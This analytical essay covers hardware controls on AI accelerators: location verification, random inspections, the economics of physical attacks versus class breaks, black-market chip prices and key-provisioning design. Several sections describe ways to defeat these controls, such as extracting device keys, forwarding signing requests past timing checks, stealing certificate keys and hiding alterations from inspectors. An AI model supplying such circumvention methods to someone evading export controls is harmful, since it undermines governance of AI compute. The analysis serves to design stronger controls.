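Most people who unlock a Nintendo Switch need to unlock only one. A state that wants to train a large AI model without permission has to unlock thousands of accelerators, while a spy who wants to copy a finished model may need only one. The fewer chips an attacker needs, the less it matters whether the attack is a class break, because even a high marginal cost is a small obstacle to someone who pays it only once.

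Secrecy also matters, because opening and altering thousands of chips leaves evidence on each one that the owner must hide, while loading a forged licence onto them may leave almost none.

### From one device to tens of thousands

Aarne and Petrie sort attacks on flexHEG devices by the attacker's goal. Taking a protected model out of the system may require compromising only one device. Running a model against the rules, or fine-tuning it (training it further after it is finished), requires compromising a few devices, or more at a larger scale. Breaking rules on developing new models requires compromising a large number.

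Breaking one device can be enough to steal a model, because a copy works as well as the original. A large model is spread across the memory of many chips, but if those chips trust any device with a valid attestation, one compromised device could request the pieces from each in turn. Inspectors who find the compromised device a month later cannot undo the theft. Hardware that can only be attacked one device at a time therefore gives little protection to a model that many people would pay millions to steal.

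A rough calculation shows why training is different. The EU's AI Act, as Ansari explains, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If a large run achieves 40% of that, it needs

10^25 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds,

or about 290,000 days of work for one chip. Finishing in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips. For a run of 10^26 operations, the level to which some researchers would raise the EU threshold, it would take 32,000.

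With only 100 unlocked chips, the smaller run would take about eight years, but they could fine-tune a stolen model or run it for many users. A laboratory that can unlock 100 chips a year therefore seriously threatens rules about how people use models, but hardly threatens a limit on training. Aarne and Petrie expect some people to get small amounts of unregulated computing whatever the rules, and think the system could still govern the most powerful models. That is plausible for training those models, but less so for preventing people from copying them.

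Petrie and Aarne also set different hardware requirements depending on the control's purpose. The table combines their requirements with the numbers above.

| Purpose of the control | Devices an attacker needs | Least the hardware must do |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic rules on large training runs | Thousands | Sometimes nothing, if a trusted cloud company can check use |
| Verifying past use under a treaty | Thousands | Show that someone has tampered |
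| Enforcing limits on future use | Thousands | Disable the accelerator before the control fails |
| Preventing theft of a model | Perhaps one | Keep the attacker from reading the keys or the model |

The second and third rows need different hardware because visible damage deters an attack in only one of them. A state proving its past behaviour wants the other parties to believe it, and a broken seal would ruin the proof. But a promise about future use gives little assurance if the state can take delivery of the chips, wait, and then openly remove the control. For proofs of past behaviour, Petrie and Aarne therefore accept an enclosure that merely shows damage, but for promises about future use they want one that permanently disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it.

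### What a location check measures

For smuggling, the number of chips that must be broken depends on the size of the shipment. An owner who wants to hide the move from location verification needs a false answer for each chip at every check. The smuggler who shipped 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China would have needed 2,400 false answers at each check.

Suppose chip 17 is registered in Kuala Lumpur. To check how far away it is, a server called a landmark requests an ordinary signed attestation, which does not state the chip's location, and times the reply. A delay can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer.

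Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to travel there and back, and about 25 through optical fibre, where light is slower. If the chip has to reply to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the landmark. A machine in Malaysia that forwarded the message to Shenzhen and waited for the signature would miss the deadline.

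To pass the check, the owner normally has to leave a copy of chip 17's device key in a machine near the landmark. One cheap computer could hold thousands of stolen keys and respond to the checks for the whole shipment, but someone would first have to extract each key without destroying the chip.

CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to detect a chip's move from Malaysia to China, but not its move to another customer across town. Location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese AI companies have used advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres, and those chips would pass the check without tampering.

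The owner can also let a chip stop answering location checks. A missed check does not by itself halt the chip, so an owner who doesn't mind being noticed doesn't need to break anything. CSET therefore expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, and wants physical inspections to follow up on the leads.

An owner who wants more chips has more reason to worry about a lead. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at a computer supplier with a Malaysian office who would gladly install tracking software if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A shell company set up for a single purchase has no such reason to cooperate. Its owners need false answers only until the chips are out of reach, or for as long as they want to keep buying under the same name.

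### Which failures would defeat every location check?

Altered firmware is less useful against a location check than against a licence. The owner of chip 17 can run any firmware on it in Shenzhen, but the chip's signature still has to travel to Kuala Lumpur. The owner needs a flaw that lets software read the device key, not just use it. With such a flaw, a program could copy the key from every chip before the shipment left, which would be a class break even though all the keys are different.

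Several other failures would also free the whole fleet:

- A thief could steal the maker's certificate key, which the maker uses to vouch that a device key belongs to a genuine chip. The thief could then create a new key and certify it as chip 17's. This works if the verifier trusts any valid certificate, but not if it compares each key with a list made at the factory.
- The landmarks' random numbers could be predictable. The chips could then sign months of replies before leaving, and a computer in Malaysia could send them at the right moments.
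- The device keys could be weak, like the shorter ROCA keys, and cheap enough to crack one by one.
- An intruder could change the verifier's records to show every chip in its proper place, without touching a chip at all.

CSET recommends that a trusted third party, certified by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. If one operator ran everything, intruders would have a single place to attack, so that operator would need much better security than an ordinary compliance contractor.

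A subtler mistake is to time the server instead of the chip. An accelerator sits inside a server that has its own processor and network connection. If the system times the server's reply and checks the chip's signature separately, the owner can leave a server in Kuala Lumpur to answer the timed message and forward the signing request to the chip in Shenzhen. One program could do this for thousands of chips without stealing any keys. To prevent this, the landmark has to time the chip's signed reply.

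### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Congress is close to requiring some form of checking. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders have agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control measures. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. As of 4 December, the leaders had not released the final text, and the bill was not yet law.

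The draft leaves the method open. MIT Technology Review's report of 12 November, as Newsroom America summarises it, lists inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and location signals that a GPU would have to send when it comes online. Rehman points out that any one of these would satisfy the bill and that the Commerce Department would choose. The choice matters a great deal for class breaks because an inspection involves no key to steal, whereas a dishonest company can make a false statement about 50,000 chips as easily as about one, without any hacking.

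CSET judged the options on accuracy, security, repeatability and how far a regulator can verify the result. It found timed signals more robust than inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail in chips for examination, and cheaper than visits once many chips are in use. It would still let companies choose their own methods at first, and have the government consider a single mandate after a period of testing. During that period, a flaw in one company's system would not compromise the controls on chips covered by another, although some systems would probably be poor.

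Nvidia already has software that could serve this purpose. In December 2025 it announced an optional service that customers could install to monitor how their GPUs were running. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It gave no date for the requirement to begin. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

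A program on the customer's server collects data about the GPUs and sends it to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's May 2026 description, the newest chips also sign measurements of their own firmware, using certificates that trace back to Nvidia. A remote Nvidia service compares these measurements with expected values, daily or on demand, and reports a pass or fail. For location, the software uses server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia's May description does not explain how the delay is tied to the chip's signature. If the two aren't tied, forwarding the signing request could defeat the location check for a whole fleet.

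The gap is bigger for the H100. Fleet Intelligence can monitor H100s, but it supports attestation only on the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For an H100, Nvidia has to rely on a report from a computer that the owner controls. The program's source code is public, so customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest owner could presumably write a replacement that reports whatever they want. They would need to write it only once. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers to check that products are where they should be, and for H100s those visits are probably a stronger test than the software's reports.

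Fleet Intelligence only reads data, so it would not stop a smuggled chip from computing. Representative Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would have to be verified before they could connect. Owners could then no longer avoid the check by letting a chip stop reporting, and smugglers would have a much stronger reason to look for a class break.

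### What random inspections can find

Many physical attacks leave marks, such as a ground-down package, a substitute chip or a broken enclosure, though power measurements don't always do so. Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because finding one altered chip is enough to expose the owner.

The arithmetic is the same as for finding devices with a backdoor. If a share f of the chips is altered and inspectors examine s chips at random, the chance that they examine at least one altered chip is

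1 − (1 − f)^s.

For a fleet of 100,000 chips, this gives:

| Altered chips | 30 inspections | 300 inspections | 3,000 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip takes about 3/f inspections, where f is the share of chips altered. The size of the fleet hardly matters. If the owner had altered a tenth of the chips, thirty inspections would work as well on a fleet of a million as on one of 100,000.

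An owner who altered 3,200 of the 100,000 chips for the 90-day training run would have about a 62% chance of being caught if inspectors checked 30 chips. If they checked 30 chips each month for three months, the chance would rise to about 95%. To keep the chance of being caught in the first 30 checks below 10%, the owner could alter only about 350 chips. But then the run would take more than two years, and inspectors checking 30 chips a month would have about a 94% chance of finding an altered chip before it ended.

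Inspection therefore adds a risk of detection to per-device attacks, which laboratory prices don't include. The risk rises with the number of chips altered, so inspection works best against attackers who need the most chips. It hardly works against the theft of a model, for which an attacker may need to alter only one chip. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, 30 inspections have a 0.03% chance of finding it.

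The calculation depends on the owner not knowing which chips inspectors will choose. Rehman objects that the draft Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random, so an owner who knew the date could remove incriminating equipment beforehand.

The inspectors also need to choose serial numbers from the export records and ask the owner to produce those chips. If they pick machines from the racks in a data centre instead, they will never pick a chip that is already in China. A few missing chips might have broken and been scrapped, but an owner would struggle to explain a thousand.

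Inspectors may also fail to recognise an altered chip. If they spot the alteration with probability d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − fd)^s.

With 10,000 altered chips and 30 inspections, the chance of discovery is 96% if inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, 79% if they recognise half, and 26% if they recognise a tenth. If they recognise none, more inspections do not help.

### When there is nothing to see

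A software class break can bring d close to zero. A forged licence leaves no physical mark on the chip, and altered microcode on AMD processors disappeared whenever the processor restarted. Inspectors could request an attestation from each chip, but a flaw in the boot ROM may let the owner fake it. The owner could also restart every machine with genuine firmware before letting the inspectors in.

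The inspectors would then have to look for evidence outside the chip. Ansari rates coarse monitoring of a facility's electricity use as possible today, and notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. Training BLOOM, a large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Running 3,200 H100s at 700 watts each would use about 54,000 kilowatt-hours a day, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. If the licence records show that those chips have halted when they are still running, the facility's electricity use will show that the records are wrong.

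Power monitoring works less well if the owner is allowed to use the chips for something else. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. An owner could run permitted work on some days and forbidden training on others while using about the same amount of electricity. Power monitoring is therefore most useful against a class break that turns on chips that should be off, and less useful against one that only changes what the chips are doing.

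### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that hardware governance should aim for reliable evidence of tampering rather than unbreakable hardware. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear material using seals, cameras and visits. The seals have to make it hard for a determined government to divert material unnoticed, so that other states can respond, but they don't have to be unbreakable.

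If states can already defeat the best enclosures, as Petrie and Aarne think, waiting for unbreakable hardware might delay a treaty indefinitely. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years before enough chips in use have them. A seal that a state can break only by leaving marks is easier to build. Combined with random inspections, it could make secretly altering thousands of chips very risky, even if altering each one were cheap.

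But the standard works only if inspectors can reach the chips and the owner cares what they find. Neither is true of smuggled chips, and a state can also expel a treaty's inspectors. North Korea expelled the IAEA's in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The expulsion gave clear warning but did not stop the programme. With AI chips, the warning time could be much shorter, because a state that already had the accelerators and a working class break could start a 90-day training run the week it expelled inspectors.

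If a state openly defies the controls, a regulator has to rely on expiring licences or on enclosures that disable the chip. Physical attacks are then slow and expensive for the state but no longer risky, and it can work on thousands of chips in the open. A class break would also spare it from having to attack each chip separately.

A state could also prepare in secret and defy the treaty later. Suppose it uses 20 of its 100,000 chips to develop a class break while inspections continue. Thirty random inspections would have about a 0.6% chance of including one of the 20. The state could leave every other chip unaltered, so that those chips would pass inspection, until it was ready to expel the inspectors and unlock the whole fleet.

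## What would each kind of attack cost a state that needs tens of thousands of chips?

A state that has expelled the inspectors no longer has to hide its work, but it still has to pay for the laboratory and for extra chips. Some chips will not survive a physical attack, so a state that wants 50,000 working, unlocked accelerators has to start with more than 50,000.

How many more depends on the yield, y, the share of attacked chips that still work afterwards with the control removed. To end up with N chips, the owner has to attack N/y of them. At a yield of 80%, for example, 50,000 working chips take 62,500 attempts. If each chip costs p to buy and each attempt costs a, the total is

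C = F + (N/y)(p + a),

where F is again the fixed cost of developing the attack. If each attempt occupies a workbench for d days, the whole job takes Nd/y bench-days.

The owner would have had to buy N chips anyway. Leaving F aside, the attack therefore adds

(p + a)/y − p = (p(1 − y) + a)/y

to the cost of each working chip. The term p(1 − y) is the price of ruined chips, and a is the laboratory work. A software class break ruins no chips and costs almost nothing to repeat, so only F is left.

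### A worked example

Every number in this table is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips needed (N) | 50,000 | Round number |
| Price of a chip (p) | $30,000 | A common figure for an H100 |
| Cost of each attempt (a) | $1,000 | An optimistic estimate for an ion-beam circuit edit |
| Bench time for each attempt (d) | 1 day | Mostly preparation |
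| Working days in a year | 300 | Roughly a six-day week |
| Yield (y) | 90% or 50% | Guesses, since nobody has published a yield |

Without any attack, 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion. At 90% yield, the owner has to attack about 55,600 chips to get 50,000 usable ones, and ruins about 5,600. The ruined chips cost $167 million and the laboratory work $56 million, so the attack adds about $222 million, or 15%, and takes 185 bench-years. At 50% yield, the owner ruins 50,000 chips to get 50,000 usable ones. The attack then adds $1.6 billion, or 107%, of which only $100 million is laboratory work, and takes 333 bench-years.

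An attacker spends more on ruined chips than on the laboratory once more than one attempt in 30 fails, because each failure ruins a chip that costs 30 times as much as the attempt. At a 90% yield, halving the laboratory's price would save the attacker $28 million, while raising the yield to 95% would save $91 million.

Delay can cost the state more than the ruined chips and laboratory work together. To finish in a year at 90% yield, it needs 185 benches running at once. If each chip needs the ion beam for only an hour, about two dozen ion-beam machines working eight hours a day could serve all the benches, and a state can afford that many. Even on this schedule, the average chip waits six months for its turn, which is a sixth of a three-year working life. That lost time is worth about $5,000 a chip, or $250 million across the fleet. The loss is smaller if the owner can use the chips for permitted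 work while they wait.

Suppose the state instead finds a class break, for an assumed F of $100 million. Spread over 50,000 chips, that is $2,000 each, less than half the $4,444 that the physical attack adds at 90% yield, and the chips don't have to wait for a bench. Fifty thousand chips is not an especially large cluster (xAI's Colossus opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s), and the gap widens with scale. For 200,000 chips, the class break would cost $500 each, while the physical attack would still cost $4,444 each and take 741 bench-years.

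The physical attack can be cheaper for a smaller fleet. With these numbers, and no development cost for the physical attack, the two attacks cost the same at 22,500 chips, or at about 3,100 chips if the yield is only 50%.

A per-device attack also doesn't have to use an ion beam. Suppose a technician could defeat the control in an hour by soldering on a glitching chip, as on the later Nintendo Switch, for $100 in labor and parts, and ruined one accelerator in a hundred. That would take 21 bench-years and add about $400 a chip, or $20 million for the fleet, far less than the $100 million class break.

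### The same sums at 2026 prices

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. A server with eight of the newer B300s had a US list price of around $550,000 in April, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Reuters. That is about $68,750 per chip, including its share of the server. This somewhat overstates the loss from ruining one chip, because the rest of the server still works. But buyers have to pay for the whole server, because the B300 ships only inside complete systems, according to a pricing guide from the cloud company Thunder Compute (2026).

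| Cost for 50,000 working chips | At $30,000 a chip | At $68,750 a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | $1.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Added by a physical attack, 90% yield | $222 million (15%) | $438 million (13%) |
| Added by a physical attack, 50% yield | $1.6 billion (107%) | $3.5 billion (103%) |
| Added by a $100 million class break | $100 million (7%) | $100 million (3%) |

At B300 prices, the percentages for the physical attack hardly change, but the dollar amounts roughly double, because most of the cost is ruined chips. The class break costs the same whatever the chips' price, and it becomes cheaper than the physical attack at about 11,400 chips, even if the physical attack has a 90% yield.

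These figures assume that the state can replace a ruined chip at the list price. If it received 50,000 governed chips under an agreement and cannot buy more, a 50% yield leaves it with 25,000, whatever its budget.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, mainly by a secret project with about $1 billion. A state attacking openly is its more ambitious case. If the $1 billion had to cover both B300s and the attack, physically attacking each chip would give the project about 12,900 unlocked chips at 90% yield and 7,200 at 50%. A class break costing $100 million would give it 13,100. At this scale, a high-yield physical attack is nearly as useful as a class break, but a low-yield one could leave the project with fewer than 10,000 chips.

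### Finding an attack and repeating it

Companies that certify smartcards have long assessed the first use of an attack separately from its repetition. Their European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators give each attack two scores. "Identification" covers the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and ends with a step-by-step script. "Exploitation" covers the effort of repeating the attack on another card, assuming a different attacker has the script.

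Both scores are based on time, expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment and the number of cards needed. Effort that the attacker must repeat often earns more points. For example, work that takes between an hour and a day scores 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation. The evaluators add the two scores, and if the easiest attack they find totals 31 or more, they rate the card as resistant even to attackers with "high" potential.

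Under one rule that applies directly to class breaks, if the first attack reveals a secret master key that all the cards share, exploitation generally earns no points because the script already contains the key.

The illustrative scores below show how the rules might apply to two attacks on a governed accelerator. Both attacks begin with the same laboratory project. In one, the laboratory learns to edit a circuit but must repeat the edit on every chip. In the other, it reads out a key that every chip shares.

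| Factor | Finding either attack | Repeating the circuit edit | Using the shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 (over a month) | 3 (under a day) | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) | 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | 4 (closely held) | 0 (in the script) | 0 |
| Chips needed | 1 (10 to 29) | 0 (under 10) | 0 |
| Equipment | 5 (over €200,000) | 6 (over €200,000) | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 13 | 0 |

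The circuit edit totals 33, which is in the top band. The shared key totals 20, which is in the lowest band that earns a rating at all, although the laboratory did the same work to find it. (A separate note says that attacks needing such expensive equipment should rate at least "moderate", two bands higher, but that still leaves the shared key below the circuit edit.)

Real evaluations can produce a more even split. In a presentation published by the industry body GlobalPlatform (2025), a voltage glitch that makes a device accept forged firmware gets 14 points for identification and 14 for exploitation. The scoring follows ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), which covers equipment inside protective enclosures and so comes closer to flexHEG. The glitch's time scores correspond to more than a month to find the attack and at most a day to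 repeat it.

A regulator could use the two scores but should be careful about adding them. Adding can give the same total to an attack that is hard to find but effortless to repeat and one that is easy to find but laborious to repeat, and an owner of 50,000 chips would much prefer the first.

The smartcard scale also leaves out the most expensive part of a physical attack on accelerators. In the exploitation phase, it adds no points for samples if the attack needs fewer than ten. Yields of 90% and 15% therefore score the same, since even at 15% an attacker needs only about seven cards for each success. That makes sense when a card costs a few dollars, but seven B300s cost $480,000.

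### What sets the price of a class break?

The $100 million assumed for F is a round number, and the real figure could be much lower. The closest thing to a market price is what brokers offer for undisclosed software flaws, which they resell mainly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. In 2023 a Russian broker, Operation Zero, advertised up to $20 million for a complete attack on a phone. At $20 million, a class break would cost $400 a chip across 50,000 accelerators.

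| Number of chips | F = $20 million | F = $100 million | F = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20,000 each | $100,000 each | $1 million each |
| 50,000 | $400 each | $2,000 each | $20,000 each |
| 200,000 | $100 each | $500 each | $5,000 each |

Phone exploit prices are an imperfect guide to what an exploit for AI chips would sell for. Anyone can buy an iPhone to experiment on, and a researcher who finds a flaw has several possible customers. Far fewer people have access to a B300, so fewer are looking for flaws, which could push the price up. A phone exploit also loses most of its value once Apple fixes the flaw, while the owner of a governed accelerator can refuse the fix and keep using the exploit. A buyer with a large fleet might therefore pay much more than the price of a phone exploit, though finding the flaw needn't cost more. For example, Google's researchers broke AMD's microcode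 check after noticing that AMD had reused a published example key.

A search for a class break can also fail, whereas a physical attack with a known yield has a fairly predictable price. If each $100 million search has a probability q of success and the state keeps trying until one works, it should expect to spend $100 million/q. At B300 prices and 90% yield, the physical attack costs $438 million, so searching is cheaper on average if q is above about 23%. At 50% yield, q only has to be above 3%. A rich state would probably try both at once, so that it could fall back on the physical attack if its searches failed.

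AI may be reducing F. During 2026, AI systems found many software flaws, although it is unclear how far this applies to accelerator firmware. Outsiders usually have only the compiled firmware, which is harder to analyse than source code, and they may first have to extract or decrypt it. The maker has the source code, the design documents and as many test chips as it wants. If both sides use equally good AI systems before a release, the maker should find more flaws.

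After the release, some of that advantage goes to the attacker. When the maker fixes a flaw, an AI system can compare the old and new firmware to work out what the flaw was. An owner who has kept chips on older firmware can then install the flawed version and exploit it. Each old flaw the maker finds and fixes gives this owner another one to choose from.

The boot ROM's code is short, so AI could help the maker check it very thoroughly, perhaps even prove mathematically that it does what it should. But the maker has to finish checking before the factory makes the chip, while attackers can keep looking for flaws as long as the chip is in use. A boot ROM finished in 2026 may have to withstand attackers using the AI systems of 2031. Even a proof that the code is correct wouldn't protect the chip from a voltage glitch.

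### What else could the state buy?

No sensible state would pay more to unlock a chip than it would pay for equivalent computing without the lock. If an ungoverned chip costs q on the black market, buying governed chips and attacking them is cheaper only if

(p + a)/y < q,

again ignoring F. The lowest worthwhile yield is therefore (p + a)/q.

The black-market price of a B300 server in China rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in April 2026, as Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters and The Next Web summarised. By June, Nvidia's own version, the DGX B300, cost over $1.1 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported offers of up to $3.4 million, five to six times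 the US price. On 3 December, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026) reported a price of $3 million.

The next table compares these prices with the US list price of $68,750 a chip and an attack costing $1,000 an attempt.

| Date | Black-market price per chip | Most that unlocking 50,000 chips could be worth | Lowest worthwhile yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $71,000 | $0.1 billion | 98% |
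| April 2026 | $125,000 | $2.8 billion | 56% |
| June 2026 | $138,000 | $3.4 billion | 51% |
| December 2026 | $375,000 | $15.3 billion | 19% |

In late 2025, a physical attack would have had to work almost every time to be worthwhile. A year later, the attacker could have ruined four chips out of five and still saved money. This was because stricter enforcement had made ungoverned chips scarce, which made a way of unlocking governed ones more valuable, and not because of any change in laboratory techniques.

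The December figure is almost certainly too high for a purchase of this size. It is an asking price for single servers, and a state that needs 50,000 chips would have to find 6,250 of them. According to 方, resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out and that buyers had to settle for older chips. An attacker with a 19% yield would also need to buy nearly 270,000 governed chips, which might make the seller suspicious.

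Smuggling continues, but CSET notes that nobody knows the exact volume. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia calling it "a drop in the bucket". Even a small share of Nvidia's output could be a lot of chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its cost estimates that total shipments of Nvidia's Blackwell generation are 4.5 to 5 million units, and one per cent of that is about 50,000 chips.

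If every new accelerator had a working control, smuggled ones would need unlocking too, so smuggling alone would be enough only for older chips made without the control. Demand for those is already strong. The price of servers with the five-year-old A100 roughly tripled in about six months, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware.

Renting is far cheaper for a state with a single project. 方 reports that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. Renting 50,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $780 million, compared with $3.9 billion to buy the chips and attack them at 90% yield. Over a year, though, the rent comes to $63,000 a chip, almost the purchase price.

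Renting also requires a provider willing to rent out its chips. A US rule that took effect in mid-November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, and B300 rental prices inside China have since risen by nearly 10%. Some chips seem to be up for resale instead. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, describes reports of thousands of B300s going on sale after the rule, and a Shenzhen vendor who also sells to Russians and Iranians.

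Of the alternatives, Chinese chips are the hardest to price. In April Semafor reported that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei's chips. It also reported that Nvidia's chief executive thought China had enough energy to make up for less efficient chips by using more of them. By December Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. If those chips become good enough, the most anyone would pay to unlock an Nvidia chip will fall, even if no more servers are smuggled.

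Export policy can lower that limit too. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that a cluster of B30As, weaker Blackwell chips designed for sale to China, would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak performance and memory bandwidth. If China could buy B30As freely and without controls, attacking B300s would be worthwhile only at yields above about 85%. IFP opposed such sales because they would shrink the US lead in computing power, but they would also leave China with little reason to attack the controls.

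### Is attacking thousands of chips "economically implausible"?

Many states could afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one if each attempt cost $1,000. At a 90% yield, the 3,200 chips needed for a 90-day training run at the EU's threshold would cost an extra $28 million at B300 prices and take 12 bench-years. At a 50% yield, they would cost an extra $226 million and take 21 bench-years. At these costs, Ansari is wrong to consider such an attack "economically implausible" even for a highly capable state.

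A surcharge of 13% to 15% on a fleet of 50,000 chips is not prohibitive either. IFP thought state subsidies could "easily" cover the 20% premium for B30As. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a rough guess of the extra cost law-abiding AI developers would accept for having a control installed: 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. A government that badly wanted to remove the control would presumably accept at least as much, and buyers in China have recently been offered servers at five times the US price.

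Ansari could still be right for a technical reason. Nobody has shown that an edited accelerator works, and the one-day bench time comes from an attack that destroyed a much simpler chip. The number of benches needed to unlock 50,000 chips in a year depends heavily on whether edited chips work and how long each one takes.

| Bench time per attempt | 90% yield | 50% yield | 10% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
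| 1 day | 185 | 333 | 1,667 |
| 5 days | 926 | 1,667 | 8,333 |
| 20 days | 3,704 | 6,667 | 33,333 |

A state could probably equip and staff 185 benches. Several thousand would require a new industry, with more skilled operators than the state could easily train before the chips became obsolete. In the bottom right corner, the attacker would also have to ruin 450,000 accelerators. The attack becomes implausible somewhere between those corners, but skilled labour and the number of surviving chips limit it more than money does.

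A chipmaker could narrow down the yield fairly cheaply by hiring a good failure-analysis laboratory to attack its accelerators. Once the laboratory had developed a method, trying it on 30 B300s would cost about $2.1 million at the prices used here. If 15 survived, the true yield would probably be between about 31% and 69%, which would rule out the 90% case.

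## Which choices about keys stop one break from spreading?

A regulator would learn from such a test what a per-device attack costs. But an attacker who can steal a signing key or read a shared secret can avoid that expense. Designers can prevent some of these cheaper attacks by choosing which keys a chip holds, who else has copies, and how many chips each key controls.

### Leave the licence secret out of the chip

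A chip that only checks licences can use the regulator's public key, so it doesn't need to hold a secret. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts that key in the firmware, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* wires it permanently into the silicon. In both designs, imaging a chip or recording its power use during a licence check reveals nothing secret, so an attacker can't start a class break by reading a shared secret from one ruined chip.

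The owner can still try to alter the chip or steal the regulator's private key. Where the designer stores the public key affects both attacks.

| Location of the public key | What an owner must do to replace it | What the maker can do if someone steals the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Get altered firmware past secure boot | Put a new public key in an update |
| Fuses set at the factory | Alter each chip | Switch to a spare key, if the chip has one |
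| Wiring fixed in the silicon | Alter each chip | Nothing for chips already made |

*Embedded Off-Switches* favors fixed wiring because nobody can then set the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. With fixed wiring, however, a stolen private key keeps working for as long as the chips do.

Public keys also depend on mathematical assumptions that might prove false. As a hedge, *Embedded Off-Switches* suggests using AES-256, a cipher in which both sides hold the same secret key, in some of the checking circuits. That puts a secret back in the chip. If every chip has a different secret, extracting one unlocks only that chip, but the regulator needs a list of all the secrets to issue licences. A thief who copied the list could unlock every chip without physical access to any of them.

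### How does a chip get a key that nobody else has?

Attestation needs a secret inside the chip, and that secret should be different in every chip. Traditionally, a factory machine generates the secret as a random number and writes it into the chip's fuses. If the machine keeps a log of these secrets, someone who steals the log has every device key.

Apple moved this step into the processor. Since the A9, the Secure Enclave has generated its own secret, called the UID, and written it to fuses during manufacture. Apple (2024) says that neither it nor its suppliers can see or store the UID.

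The regulator then needs a reason to believe that a device key belongs to a real chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open-source security module that chipmakers can build into data-centre processors, shows how this works:

1. The chip receives a secret seed, which it can generate itself.
2. Its boot ROM calculates a private key and a public key from the seed.
3. The chip sends out a request containing the public key.
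4. The maker signs a certificate for that public key.

The private key never leaves the chip. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, a chip must have both the certificate and its programmed fuses before it is fully operational.

An attacker in the factory could submit their own public key at step 3, and the maker would then certify a chip that does not exist. According to CHIPS Alliance, the first version of Caliptra did not fully prevent this, and version 2.0 protects the requests against alteration. A regulator could also compare the number of certificates with the number of chips that left the factory.

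### Keys from manufacturing accidents

A physical unclonable function, or PUF, avoids storing the key. Factories cannot make two transistors exactly alike, so even two with the same design respond slightly differently to the same voltage. A circuit can compare many pairs and turn the differences into a string of ones and zeros. The string is different on every chip, and even the maker cannot choose it or copy it into another chip. It exists only while the power is on, so an attacker cannot read it from a switched-off chip the way IOActive read the RP2350's antifuses.

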